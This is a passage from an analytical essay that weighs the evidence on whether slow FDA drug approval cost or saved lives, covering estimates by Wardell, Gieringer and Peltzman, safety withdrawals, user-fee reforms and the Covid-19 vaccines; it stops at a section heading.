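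Wardell and Lasagna's clearest estimate of lives lost concerned sleeping pills. For five years, British doctors had a benzodiazepine sleeping pill, much safer in overdose than the older barbiturates, while American doctors had none approved for that use. Extrapolating from American poisoning reports, they estimated that sedatives and sleeping pills caused at least 3,700 accidental deaths in a five-year period. One of the safer drugs had taken a third of the market in New Zealand, so they judged that a third of the American deaths, or about 1,200, had been preventable.

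This is a plausible argument that the lag killed people, but the figure of 1,200 depends on more than approval. Wardell and Lasagna's scenario also requires vigorous promotion and official endorsement of the safer drug, and it assumes that people who later took an overdose would have been as likely as anyone else to switch.

### Beta-blockers and the practolol example

Beta-blockers reduce the effect of adrenaline on the heart. Propranolol, the first one sold in the United States, became available there in 1968, three years after Britain approved it, and the FDA cleared it only for relatively minor uses. The FDA did not approve it for angina until 1973, and by 1975 had still not approved it for high blood pressure. British specialists and some American experts were using it for both conditions. American doctors could legally prescribe it for unapproved uses but would be in a weaker position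 if a patient sued.

Newer beta-blockers took even longer. Large American trials of every beta-blocker except propranolol stopped for a time because these drugs were suspected of causing tumors in one strain of mouse. Wardell and Lasagna objected that scientists abroad did not fully accept the basis for this suspicion, and that some patients who could not tolerate propranolol would benefit from another beta-blocker.

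British doctors began prescribing practolol, one of the newer drugs, around 1970. It damaged the eyes and skin of some long-term users, and its manufacturer withdrew the tablets from general use in the mid-1970s. Gieringer estimates about 1,000 British casualties and notes that doctors discovered the side effects only after 250,000 patient-years of use. A trial that followed 2,000 people for a year would have covered less than one percent of that use, so a somewhat longer American review would probably have missed the problem too.

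Defenders of the FDA cited practolol as evidence that the drug lag protected Americans. In 1979, when the injuries it caused were already known, Wardell replied that practolol would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it optimally in heart attack patients. Wardell expected the toxicity to be small, controllable and acceptable to people at such risk.

Scaled up to the American population, the British toll would be about 4,000 casualties over several years, far fewer than the estimated 10,000 lives a year, so the injuries do not refute the estimate. The estimate is weak because it compares practolol with no treatment, when other beta-blockers could provide much the same benefit. In November 1981 the FDA approved timolol for preventing second heart attacks and estimated that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. Propranolol was already on the American market. Heart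 attack patients mainly lacked good evidence that a beta-blocker would help them, and doctors willing to prescribe one on that evidence.

Practolol therefore makes a poor example for either side. Americans did escape its side effects, but no company ever submitted it to the FDA, so the agency cannot take credit for rejecting it or blame for holding up the application. (The interruption of American trials may have discouraged the manufacturer from applying.)

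Timolol is a better test of approval delay. The FDA approved it for heart attack survivors seven months after the main trial was published. Gieringer calculates that 4,000 to 5,800 people died preventably in the meantime, assuming that every suitable patient would have received the drug immediately. The estimate rises to 45,000 to 70,000 deaths when Gieringer counts the delay from 1974, when the first clinical evidence for beta-blockers in these patients appeared. For most of the seven years between that evidence and approval, researchers were still finding out whether the treatment worked, so that time was not approval delay. Timolol was on sale in Britain from June 1974, but it would have helped heart attack survivors only if their doctors had known to prescribe it.

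### A balance sheet for the FDA

Gieringer also tried to estimate a total for all drugs, and critics of the FDA still quote the result. By this estimate, American caution prevented about 5,000 casualties per decade, or 10,000 in the worst case, while delay caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade.

The estimate of the benefit comes from a list of drug accidents between 1950 and 1980 that each killed or disabled at least 100 people. If the United States had suffered at the same rate as other developed countries, it might have had another 1,000 deaths and 8,000 injuries, roughly equivalent to one thalidomide disaster every two or three decades. Three episodes dominate the list: thalidomide, a concentrated asthma inhaler that killed about 3,500 people in Britain and elsewhere, and the diarrhea drug clioquinol, which left thousands of Japanese people with nerve damage. Of the three drugs, the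 FDA had withheld approval only from thalidomide, but it had ended nonprescription sales of clioquinol in 1961, nine years before Japan banned it.

For the cost, Gieringer estimated how far new drugs had reduced the American death rate between 1950 and 1977. If a delay pushes back all such gains by the same amount, the lives lost per decade are

L = 10 × (R / 27) × N × d

where R is the reduction in the annual death rate due to drugs, 27 the number of years over which it occurred, N the population and d the delay in years. Gieringer's R is between 50 and 102 deaths per 100,000 people. With a population of 200 million, which reproduces the published figures, a one-year delay costs 37,000 to 76,000 lives per decade. Leaving out tuberculosis, whose main drugs arrived before 1950, lowers the bottom of the range to 32,000. Gieringer then applied the FDA's average approval times for important drugs,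 which various reports put at 8 to 19 months. Eight months at the low rate gives 21,000 lives, and 19 months at the high rate gives 120,000.

This calculation uses different baselines for benefit and harm. It estimates the benefit by comparing the United States with countries that also reviewed drugs, but it estimates the harm from the FDA's entire review time, as if other countries had none. Correcting this may make little difference. Gieringer cites a study by Congress's General Accounting Office that found approval was 6 to 18 months faster in four out of five foreign countries, and delays of that length would mean 16,000 to 114,000 lives lost.

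A more serious problem is that over 70 percent of the estimated reduction in deaths comes from high blood pressure and stroke. Gieringer acknowledges that doctors rarely prescribed blood pressure drugs until a public education campaign more than a decade after the first ones were approved. Earlier approval might therefore have prevented few of these deaths, although the FDA may have contributed to the slow uptake by approving the drugs only for severe cases. Without blood pressure and stroke, the same formula gives about 2,000 to 35,000 lives per decade. Excluding both conditions entirely is an extreme correction, but it shows how much the result depends on one group of drugs.

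The remaining inputs are also rough. Gieringer estimated the contribution of drugs from mortality statistics and conversations with medical experts, and most of the gains came from drugs approved before 1962, when delays were short. The estimate of the benefits of delay omits accidents with fewer than 100 casualties, and one more large disaster would change it greatly. The two estimates also use different units, since most of the 5,000 casualties are injuries. *Economists’ Judgments about the FDA*, a collection of quotations that favors looser rules, inserts "not lives" after the number. In his estimate of the harm from delay, Gieringer did not count the strokes and other disabling illnesses that earlier access to drugs would have prevented.

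Gieringer's figures make it believable that delay caused thousands of deaths per decade, but they do not establish that it caused several times as many deaths as it prevented.

### Drugs that had to come off the market

If slower approval protects patients, a slower country should have to withdraw fewer drugs for safety reasons. Bakke, Wardell and Lasagna (1984), in *Drug discontinuations in the United Kingdom and the United States*, found little difference between the two countries. Among drugs introduced since 1964, companies had discontinued eight in Britain and five in the United States when their safety was in question. Among those introduced after 1974, they had discontinued three in Britain and four in the United States. Such discontinuations affected about 2 percent of all drugs introduced.

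Sidney Wolfe of the consumer group Public Citizen reached the opposite conclusion in the 1990s. He counted safety withdrawals through the end of 1992 among drugs first marketed in 1970 or later, and found 31 in France, 30 in Germany, 23 in Britain and nine in the United States. The drug industry objected that a country that approves more drugs will naturally withdraw more, according to the trade publication BioWorld.

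Whether to adjust for the number of drugs approved depends on the question. The share of drugs withdrawn indicates how well a regulator screens the drugs it approves. The total number withdrawn indicates how many bad drugs reached patients, but a country can reduce it by approving fewer drugs, including good ones. Neither shows how many people took a drug before it was withdrawn.

Abraham and Davis (2005), in *A comparative analysis of drug safety withdrawals*, investigated why Britain had more than twice as many safety withdrawals as the United States between 1971 and 1992. They interviewed regulators and industry scientists and obtained unpublished regulatory records. They considered whether Britain had simply approved more drugs, whether companies had taken less safe drugs there first, whether British officials were better at spotting safety problems, and whether the FDA had learned from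 problems in Europe. They concluded that the main reason was stricter American review, which took longer but kept out unsafe drugs that Britain had approved. Their study is better evidence for caution than a count of withdrawals alone, but it doesn't measure what patients lost when the same strictness delayed good drugs.

Evidence from thalidomide's use abroad protected Americans, but a slow regulator can also produce evidence that protects patients in countries that approved a drug sooner. Most European countries approved HA-1A, an antibody for the blood infection sepsis, in 1991 based on one large trial. BioWorld reports that the FDA suspected bias in the analysis and required a second trial. An unexpectedly high death rate among certain patients halted that trial in early 1993, and the manufacturer immediately withdrew the drug in Europe.

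### When the United States goes first

The comparison with Britain cannot isolate the effect of regulation. Companies decide where to apply first, and may choose a country for its prices, its hospitals or its reputation for leniency. American firms developed the anti-inflammatory drug indomethacin and the diuretic ethacrynic acid, yet the United States was the 15th country to get each, which is evidence against a simple preference for the home market. Doctors also differ between countries. Wardell and Lasagna cite an estimate that Britons used twice as much of one class of anti-inflammatory painkillers per person as Americans did, but they could not say whether this was good or bad. Britain was also better at monitoring drugs after launch, so approving them early was less risky there than it would have been in the United States.

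A country that approves a drug later also benefits from the experience of countries that approved it earlier. In *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag*, Olson (2013) counted the adverse reactions reported in the first two years of American sales for drugs that the FDA approved from 1990 to 2004. Drugs that had been on sale abroad for longer had fewer serious reactions reported, which suggests that doctors and regulators had learned from foreign patients.

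Surprisingly, drugs launched first in the United States caused fewer serious reactions than those launched first abroad. Olson suggests that companies may submit their better applications to the FDA first. If so, part of the difference in safety between drugs launched early and late reflects companies' choices about where to launch each drug first, and a simple comparison of countries will misjudge the effect of waiting.

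By the early 2000s the old pattern had reversed. Figures from Grabowski and Wang, which Olson cites, show that the number of new drugs launched first in the United States rose from 44 in 1982–92 to 156 in 1993–2003, while first launches in the European Union fell from 260 to 151. Because the European figure combines many countries, a new drug was by then much more likely to launch first in the United States than in any one EU country. Japan and other countries outside the European Union accounted for 79 of the 228 drugs in Olson's study that went on sale abroad before they did in the United States.

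By approving drugs first, the United States exposed its patients to more of the risks that it had once learned about from other countries. *International and temporal comparative analysis of UK and US drug safety regulation* (2020) found a large increase in US safety withdrawals in 1993–2004 compared with 1971–1992. It attributes the increase to a more permissive culture at the FDA, following reforms that included the user-fee deadlines. But the United States also had fewer opportunities to learn from other countries' patients, so withdrawals could have risen even if reviewers had been as careful as before.

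## Before and after the 1962 US drug law

Comparing two countries can reveal a drug lag only for medicines that went on sale in at least one of them, so it leaves out drugs that no company developed because the required tests would have cost too much. Economists looked for such losses by comparing the years before and after 1962, when Congress began requiring companies to prove that a new drug works.

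### Counting the missing drugs

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a single active formula that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. (Popular accounts such as Henninger's *Drug Lag* put the earlier rate at 43 for the whole decade before the law. Peltzman's average of 43.5 covers only 1959 to 1962.)

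To allow for other changes in the drug market, Peltzman built a model of how many drugs would have appeared without the law. In the model, companies want a certain stock of drug formulas, which grows with the market, and each year they close part of the gap between that stock and the one they have:

n = a + bX + cP − kN

Here n is the number of new drugs in a year, X the logarithm of prescriptions sold outside hospitals, P the logarithm of spending on doctors' services, and N the number of new drugs introduced since 1945. X and P are values from about two years earlier, because a drug took about that long to develop. Peltzman estimated the constants a, b, c and k from data for 1948 to 1962. His estimate of k was 0.67, meaning that companies closed about two thirds of the gap each year. With actual market figures for the years after 1962, the model predicted 41 new drugs a year. The actual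 number was 25 lower, and Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law.

One objection to blaming the law is that drug introductions were already falling, from a peak of 63 in 1959 to 27 in 1962, just before it passed. Peltzman replied that the model explains nearly all of this drop and predicts a recovery. But he had fitted the model to the 15 years that include the drop, so its fit is weak evidence for its forecast. Better evidence for his case is that introductions had already gone through two cycles since 1948, but stayed low for eight years after 1962.

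### Britain as a comparison

Peltzman's model accounts for demand for drugs but not for how hard they were to discover. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA commissioner in the mid-1970s, argued that chemists had already found the easier drugs, and pointed out that fewer new drugs were being introduced in England, France and Germany too. Others thought that safety testing would have become more elaborate and expensive even without the 1962 law, or that thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even if the FDA had done nothing.

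Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, tried to separate these causes by using Britain as a comparison. Britain began reviewing the safety of drugs before sale in 1963 but did not require proof of efficacy until 1971. Scarcer discoveries, better toxicology and fear of another thalidomide should have affected both countries. For each one, they divided the number of new drugs discovered and introduced there by the research spending of about five years earlier:

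| Period | New drugs per research dollar, United States | New drugs per research dollar, Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–74 | 74 | 42 |

*Each country's figure for 1966–70 is set at 100.*

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened in the United States without the 1962 law, the law roughly halved what a research dollar produced. Regressions gave similar results: regulation multiplied the cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, accounting for more than a third of the total increase. Peltzman was therefore probably wrong to blame the law for the entire fall, but its effect was large. British productivity also dropped sharply after Britain introduced its own efficacy requirement.

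Grabowski and colleagues chose assumptions that would tend to understate the effect. They treated the whole British decline before 1971 as unrelated to regulation, although Britain had tightened its rules in 1963 and British firms also had to satisfy the FDA to sell in America. But they had only two years of British figures from before 1962, and they counted 1962 as a year under the new law, although introductions had already reached their low before the law passed.

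Martin Baily had earlier used the number of recent discoveries to measure how far research opportunities had run out, and found that both regulation and depletion mattered. When Grabowski and colleagues added data through 1974, Baily's measure of depletion was no longer statistically significant. They could not determine which of the other causes had contributed most.

### What the missing drugs were worth

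Fewer new drugs would be good news if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman estimated their value from consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. With a straight demand curve, it is

S = ½ × (highest price anyone would pay − actual price) × quantity

Peltzman estimated the demand curve for new drugs from their prices and market shares in different therapeutic categories. New drugs cost about 1.2 times as much as older ones in the same category just before the law, and 1.09 times as much afterwards. Their share of prescriptions fell from 12.6 to 5.5 percent, and the highest price anyone would pay for them fell from 1.87 to 1.39 times that of the older drugs. Scaled to the drug market of 1970, one year's new drugs yielded an annual consumer surplus of $51.9 million before the law and $9.9 million after it. Losing $42 million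 a year forever, discounted at 10 percent, is equivalent to losing $420 million at once, and each further year's new drugs added another loss of that size.

These figures are rough. Two ways of estimating the demand curve gave price sensitivities that differed tenfold, and Peltzman took the midpoint. Weighting the categories differently made the loss about a third smaller.

Buyers may also have overvalued drugs introduced before the law because they believed the advertising. Peltzman reasoned that demand for an overpraised drug should fall as doctors gain experience with it, so he compared demand one year and four years after each drug's introduction. Demand for drugs introduced before the law fell only slightly more than demand for later ones. This evidence suggests that buyers had wasted only $0.4 million on each year's new drugs in their first year on the market.

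He then checked this result against the choices and opinions of experts:

- Hospitals at first bought far less of the pre-1962 drugs than other buyers did, as one would expect if experts distrusted them. The drugs' average share was 5.6 percent of sales in hospitals and 14.0 percent elsewhere. But after four years the hospital share had doubled to 11.8 percent.
- Expert committees in Illinois and California listed the drugs that public assistance would pay for. Illinois included 31 percent of the drugs introduced before the law and 27 percent of those introduced after it. For California, the figures were 43 and 29 percent.
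- The American Medical Association's drug guide raised doubts about the effectiveness or value for money of 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62, and of nine of 94 from 1964–70.

The medical association's ratings are the best evidence that the law screened out poor drugs. The share of drugs rated doubtful fell from 20 to 10 percent, although a difference this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. Peltzman used the ratings to estimate the law's savings in dollars, making pessimistic assumptions, for example that a drug of unproven value was worth nothing. On those assumptions, the law saved buyers $100 million to $150 million a year, or less than half of that if they gradually abandoned bad drugs. He estimated that it also caused $300 million to $400 million in lost surplus and added about $50 million in higher prices from weaker competition. The net cost was equivalent to a tax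 of 5 to 10 percent on the $5 billion that Americans spent on drugs each year.

Peltzman concluded that the law reduced waste mainly by cutting the number of new drugs of all kinds, so an arbitrary quota would have had much the same result. The calculation leaves out unusually dangerous and unusually valuable drugs, which Peltzman analyzed separately and judged to increase the net cost.

### Can doctors tell whether a drug works?

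Peltzman's method depends heavily on buyers learning a drug's value within four years. Marc Law, an economist at the University of Vermont, writes that even a sophisticated buyer may be unable to judge a medicine's merits. Many patients recover without treatment, so a doctor who prescribes a useless drug will still see some of them get better. Steady sales may then show only that nobody has noticed the drug doesn't work. The hospitals' change of mind has the same weakness as evidence, because the same advertising could have persuaded their doctors.

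Peltzman found some evidence of learning. The 16 doubtful drugs from before the law lost an average of 12.9 percent of their market share each year. But the group is small, and four of the 16 gained share.

A much larger test came from the law itself, which required the FDA to judge the drugs already on sale. According to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, the agency had cleared more than 3,400 drugs between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone, and it asked the National Academy of Sciences to evaluate them. *The Drug Efficacy Study*, from the Academy, describes how 180 specialists in 30 panels began work in 1966. They judged each claim for a drug separately, using evidence from the manufacturers, the FDA's files and the medical literature. Two of the panels reviewed about 300 heart and circulation products, according to *Cardiovascular Drugs*, an editorial about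 the study.

By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 not effective, with 167 still pending. These figures come from Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, so they deserve some caution. If they are right, the FDA found about three in ten products ineffective after doctors had had many years to notice that they didn't work.

The review's count does not directly contradict Peltzman. Products failed if they lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness, so some that failed may have worked. The count also gives rarely bought products the same weight as popular ones. And the review covered many combinations of older ingredients. Peltzman left these out of his estimate based on the medical association's ratings, and the association's guide was especially critical of them. Introductions of combinations and duplicates fell from 298 a year to 94 after the law, so much of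 the waste the law prevented may have been in products he did not evaluate.

The review also shows how hard it is to remove a drug once it is on sale. The FDA issued a final decision on one group of hormone combinations in May 2026, 60 years after the panels began, and a few cases remain open. FDA policy lets drugs stay on the market while their cases are pending.

Another argument for the law is that buyers cannot easily organize good trials themselves. Once one doctor pays for a reliable test, every other doctor can use the result for free, and doctors may not believe a test that the manufacturer pays for. Peltzman considered in a footnote whether mandatory trials might create trust and so increase doctors' demand for new drugs, but he found that demand fell. That is a fair reply to the claim about trust, but demand for newly launched drugs captures little of the value of the knowledge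 that trials produce. A trial can stop doctors from prescribing a useless drug, or show them a new use for an old one, as the beta-blocker trials did for heart attack survivors.

### Late drugs and lost drugs

At Peltzman's discount rate of 10 percent, a drug with steady benefits loses about 17 percent of its value if it arrives two years late, and 32 percent if it arrives four years late. If the company never develops the drug, patients lose all of its value, yet the debate often treats delay and non-development as the same kind of loss.

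Peltzman's count of missing drugs doesn't separate those that were delayed from those that were never introduced, and many may only have been delayed. Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the time from a company's first spending on a drug to its sale rose from about four years in 1962 to eight in 1970, so the drugs launched over those eight years came from only about four years of projects. Even if companies had started as many projects as before and abandoned none, the delay would have halved introductions, from 41 a year to about 20. The actual average was 16.

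If that were the whole explanation, introductions should have recovered once the wait stopped growing. Grabowski and colleagues estimate that the wait leveled off in 1970, but their figures show no recovery through 1974. They also repeated the comparison with Britain, counting research money only in the years when it could have produced a drug. The law still appeared to multiply the cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.2, which would make some projects not worth starting.

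Delay is one reason companies give up on drugs. A company that needs a 10 percent annual return must earn 21 percent more from a drug if its income starts two years later. High costs also discourage companies from developing even good drugs for small markets. Peltzman found that after 1962 the average category in which companies launched an important new drug was almost twice as large as before, measured by its share of all prescriptions.

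These two losses need different remedies. Hiring more reviewers, as the FDA did after 1992, shortens the wait for a finished drug but does little to reduce the cost of the trials. Requiring fewer trials might bring back some abandoned drugs, including useless ones, but doctors would know less about all of them.

### Cheaper entry for generic drugs

Mulligan (2022) returned to the question in *Peltzman Revisited* with two recent cases, which the 2021 working-paper version describes in detail. One concerns generic copies of drugs whose patents have expired. Doctors already know these drugs, so keeping copies off the market does little to protect patients from useless medicine and mainly protects existing sellers from competition.

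In 2015 the median generic drug application took 42 months to win approval. In 2017 Congress told the FDA to prioritize drugs with few competitors, and its new commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, made competition a goal.

| Two years from | Generic approvals | Change in drug prices relative to other prices |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | 1,286 | +3.7% |
| May 2017 | 1,754 | −1.5% |
| May 2019 | 1,475 | −5.1% |

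Mulligan used a model of competition to estimate the net benefit. Each new producer lowers the price but has to pay the costs of entry, and lower profits after the patent expires discourage companies from inventing drugs. In this model, a first generic competitor does slightly more harm than good, but a second and third are clearly worthwhile. The overall gain from 2012 to 2020 was about 1 percent of what a drug earns under patent, which is probably less than the cost Peltzman attributed to the 1962 law.

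The price figures are a simple before-and-after comparison, and Medicaid enrollment, which may also affect drug prices, was changing at the same time. To calculate the gain, Mulligan assumes that lower entry costs caused all of the change in the number of competitors. He also assumes that patents already had the ideal length, and derives the harm to innovation from that assumption instead of measuring it. The case is good evidence that slow approval can be harmful when there is little left to learn, but it is little help in deciding how long to study a new drug.

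### Covid-19 vaccines

Mulligan's other case is the fast clearance of Covid-19 vaccines. Moderna settled on the genetic sequence for its vaccine on January 13, 2020, and had made a batch for trials by February 7. Experts expected a vaccine to take at least 12 to 18 months. The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine for emergency use on December 11 and Moderna's a week later.

Mulligan estimated what another six months of delay would have cost the United States. The simpler of his two methods counts only deaths. With 500,000 Covid-19 deaths a year, a vaccine that prevents 90 percent of them, and a value of $2.1 million per death prevented (a low figure, because many victims were old or ill), the cost is

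0.5 × 500,000 × 0.9 × $2.1 million ≈ $0.47 trillion

The other method adds the cost of the precautions people take while they wait. Mulligan had estimated that shutting down all nonessential activity for six months would cost $4.3 trillion and cut private production by about 25 percent. If a vaccine restored 5 percent of production and halved deaths, a six-month delay would cost $0.85 trillion in lost activity and $0.26 trillion in deaths, or $1.11 trillion in all. Across the assumptions he tried, the total ranges from $0.68 trillion to $2.05 trillion.

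People waiting for a vaccine also turn to substitutes that no regulator has tested. Mulligan's main example is closing schools, which he argues greatly harmed children's learning and did little to slow the disease. Even if he is wrong about schools, an estimate of the harm from delay should include the effects of what people do in the meantime.

The figure of about a trillion dollars comes from a calculation about a hypothetical delay. Mulligan assumed plausible values for the effects on production and deaths rather than estimating them from places that got vaccines at different times. The total leaves out anything that six more months of study might have revealed about side effects, and any loss of public trust from moving fast, which Mulligan leaves to future research. The episode does not isolate the effect of faster review, because the government's $20 billion program also paid for research,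 ordered doses in advance and supported mass production.

A vaccine in a pandemic is an extreme case. Almost everyone is at risk from the same disease at once, and the losses spread far beyond the patients to schools and businesses, so each month of delay does far more harm than it would for an ordinary drug. Regulators also tend to learn less from waiting after the first few months, because infection is so common that a large trial soon has enough cases to show whether the vaccine works. However, caution is still important because governments give the vaccine to hundreds of millions of healthy people, and even a rare side effect could injure many of them.

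Mulligan notes that dangerous pandemics come only once or twice a century and that none occurred in the years Peltzman studied. An average over years without a pandemic therefore leaves out what may be the greatest harm from slow approval. The harm from a delay in 2020 is also a poor guide to the harm from delaying a typical new drug.

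## What happened when drug review was made faster

The 1962 law both raised the standard of proof and lengthened the wait, so it is hard to tell which change kept drugs from patients. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 is closer to an experiment on delay alone, because it sped up the FDA's review of finished applications without changing the legal standard of safety and effectiveness.

### Fees, reviewers and target dates

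The 1992 law required the FDA to spend the companies' fees on reviewing new drugs. The application fee rose from $100,000 in 1993 to about $2.4 million in 2016, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians. By 2006, user fees supplied 42.5 percent of the FDA drug center's budget. The National Academies found that the center had used its extra staff largely to shorten reviews.

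In return, the FDA accepted a target of reviewing 90 percent of applications by a deadline, which was six months for priority drugs and eventually ten for most others. Grabowski and Wang explain in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* that a completed review need not end in approval. The FDA may turn the drug down, or call it "approvable" if the company deals with certain problems. An official with an unanswered question can therefore meet the target without approving the drug. A drug that needs several rounds of review can also take much longer than the target to reach patients.

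Berndt and colleagues (2005), whose results Grabowski and Wang cite, found that approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1992 to 14.2 months in 2002. They attributed only about two thirds of that drop, or between six and seven months, to the law, because approval times had already been falling before it.

Other changes in the same period make the effect of faster review harder to isolate. In 1997 Congress made clear that the FDA could accept one good trial plus confirmatory evidence, where it had usually expected two trials. The share of reviewed drugs that eventually won approval rose from 60 percent in the early 1990s to 80 percent by 2000. Reviewers may have become more lenient, or companies may have learned to submit better applications. More drugs were also launched first in the United States, so American reviewers had less foreign experience to learn from.

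Grabowski and Wang picture a curve on which a drug's risk falls as its review gets longer. A target date moves the FDA along the curve toward shorter reviews and higher risk. More reviewers lower the whole curve because they can do more checking in a month. Larger clinical trials, which companies were also running by then, lower it too, while losing the evidence from foreign patients raises it. Because these effects work in opposite directions, theory can't predict whether drugs approved under the law would be more or less safe than earlier ones.

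### Side effects after faster reviews

The simplest test is to compare the proportion of drugs withdrawn before and after the law, and Berndt and colleagues found that it had not changed. Because withdrawals are rare, this is evidence against a large increase but not against a moderate one. Philipson and Sun (2007), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, report that companies or the FDA withdrew only 2.5 percent of the drugs approved between 1979 and 2002. At that rate, if the FDA approved 300 drugs before a change and 300 after it, one would expect seven or eight withdrawals in each group. If the change raised the withdrawal rate by half, the second group would have about four more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

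Mary Olson studied 310 new drugs approved from 1990 to 2001. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which helped fund the study, describes it in *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*. In the drugs' first two years on the market, there were 96,751 reports of serious reactions to them, including 17,797 deaths. After adjusting for how widely each drug was used, how novel it was and other factors, Olson found that a review ten months shorter was associated with 12 percent more reports of serious reactions and 11 percent more reports of deaths.

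For an average drug in the sample, an 11 percent increase is about six more reported deaths in two years. After Olson accounted for the speed of review, user fees showed little association with side effects. The results suggest that faster review carried a risk, but they are evidence against the idea that industry money made reviewers lenient.

Grabowski and Wang came to a different conclusion. They studied drugs introduced from 1992 to 2002, using the same kind of reports, and modeled the expected number for each drug as

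E(A) = exp(αR + βN + γP)

A is the number of serious reactions reported, R stands for regulatory factors such as review time, N for features of the drug such as its novelty, and P for the patients who take it. (The full model also has an error term.) Novel drugs had more reports, and so did drugs sold abroad for less time before their American launch. After allowing for these and other factors, the study found no association between review time and reported reactions.

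The two results may be less contradictory than they look. A faster American review can shorten the time a drug spends abroad before it reaches Americans. If reviewers and doctors would have learned something useful in that time, losing it is part of the harm from speed, and a model that holds the time abroad constant leaves that harm out. But companies often decide where to launch first for reasons unrelated to the FDA, and in those cases holding it constant is right. Grabowski and Wang's result is good evidence that reviewers did not get careless, but weaker evidence that being among the first to take a drug is harmless.

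As with practolol, a longer review is unlikely to reveal a rare side effect. Grabowski and Wang note that trials would normally miss one that affects one patient in 1,000. Extra time can help officials make better use of the trial results when they set the dose, the approved uses and the warnings on the label. They can also ask the company for more data.

More reported side effects do not prove that the FDA approved drugs it should have rejected. In 1998 it approved the breast cancer drug Herceptin after slightly less than five months of review, knowing that the drug significantly raises the risk of heart failure. The agency judged that the drug was worth the risk and required a "black box" warning, its most prominent kind, from the start. A study that counts only harm would count Herceptin as a mistake.

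### Weighing the months against the harm

In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) tried to measure the benefits and harms of faster review in the same units. Philipson and Sun explain the calculation, which starts with 663 drugs on the American market between 1998 and 2002, whose lifetime sales they projected at $1,149 billion. Any sales the law brought forward were worth more, just as a payment this year is worth more than the same payment next year. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the value of sales rose by about $15 billion and the associated costs by about $4 billion, leaving companies $11 billion better off. Adding the gain to buyers, inferred from prices and quantities, brought the total gain to between $18 billion and $31 billion.

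This method gives a fairly low value to speed. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, moving all sales forward by about five months raises their value by 1.3 percent. But the method assumes that a drug launched five months late also stays useful five months longer. If a better drug replaces it on the same date regardless of when it launched, patients lose those five months of benefit.

To estimate the harm, Philipson and Sun added up the deaths reported to the FDA for drugs that it had approved under the law and that later left the market. These deaths amounted to about 55,600 lost years of life, worth $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion if each year is valued at $100,000 to $300,000. They acknowledge that this leaves out nonfatal illness. They expected three other assumptions to overstate the harm: that the drugs caused every reported death, that the FDA would never have approved any of these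 drugs without the law, and that the drugs had helped nobody.

The published estimate of the gain was slightly wider, at $14 billion to $31 billion. At $100,000 per year of life, that equals 140,000 to 310,000 years, well above the years lost. But nobody counted the lives saved by faster approval. The gain in years is the dollar estimate divided by the value of a year of life, so a higher value makes the gain smaller. At $300,000 per year, it falls to between 47,000 and 103,000 years, and the low end is less than the years lost.

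A much bigger problem is that doctors and patients report only a small share of side effects. The arthritis drug Vioxx, which Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, caused heart attacks. It accounted for 1,349 deaths in the FDA's reports. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues instead compared patients in a large California health plan who had taken Vioxx with patients on other painkillers. Scaled up to the country, their results implied 88,000 to 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease. They expected 44 percent of these to be fatal, which would be about 39,000 to 62,000 deaths. If each death meant 16.2 lost years of life, the figure Philipson and colleagues used for Vioxx, the total loss would be between 630,000 and a million years. The loss from this one drug would be at least twice the largest estimate of what the law gained.

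Graham's total is also uncertain. Another FDA official objected that the deaths came from a model and its assumptions and were not real. Still, the original conclusion would be reliable only if the true figure were many times smaller.

Faster review may be only partly to blame for the harm Vioxx caused. In 2000, the year after Vioxx went on sale, a large trial found several times as many heart attacks among people taking it as among people taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Had the review lasted two years or more, as many did before 1992, the FDA might have seen that result before deciding. But the drug stayed on the market for more than four years after the trial. The FDA could have approved Vioxx just as quickly and still prevented much of the harm by acting on the trial. At the time, user fees funded reviews but not the monitoring of drugs already on sale.

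Any single figure for the law's net effect is therefore hard to accept. Because the gains are spread over hundreds of drugs while the losses are concentrated in a few, adding or removing one disaster can reverse the answer, as it could in Gieringer's estimate for the years before 1980. According to a PharmaTimes report on a comparison of 35 years of approvals, very few of the 32 drugs withdrawn for safety reasons in that time had clearly unique benefits. A longer wait for the withdrawn drugs would have done patients little harm, if anyone could have identified them beforehand.

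### Review time and research

These estimates assume that the speed of review doesn't affect which drugs companies develop. But delay discourages companies from developing drugs, partly because it leaves them less time to sell a drug under patent, so faster review might lead to more new drugs.

*Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D* (Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues, 2020) looked for this effect by comparing diseases. Reviews in its data took 466 days on average and ranged from 46 to 1,827. Companies had fewer drugs in development for diseases where the FDA had taken longer to review drugs. Every extra two and a half months of review was associated with about one fewer drug in development, and a doubling of review time with about six fewer.

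This is relevant evidence that delay prevents some drugs from being developed as well as postponing others, but it is not strong. Drugs for diseases that are harder to treat may both raise more questions for reviewers and attract fewer companies, in which case hiring more reviewers would not bring in new projects. The effect also seems large relative to the money at stake. At a 10 percent annual return, a delay of two and a half months lowers the value of a drug's future income by about 2 percent, although the loss would be greater for a drug with only a few years left on its patent.

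### The rush before the deadline

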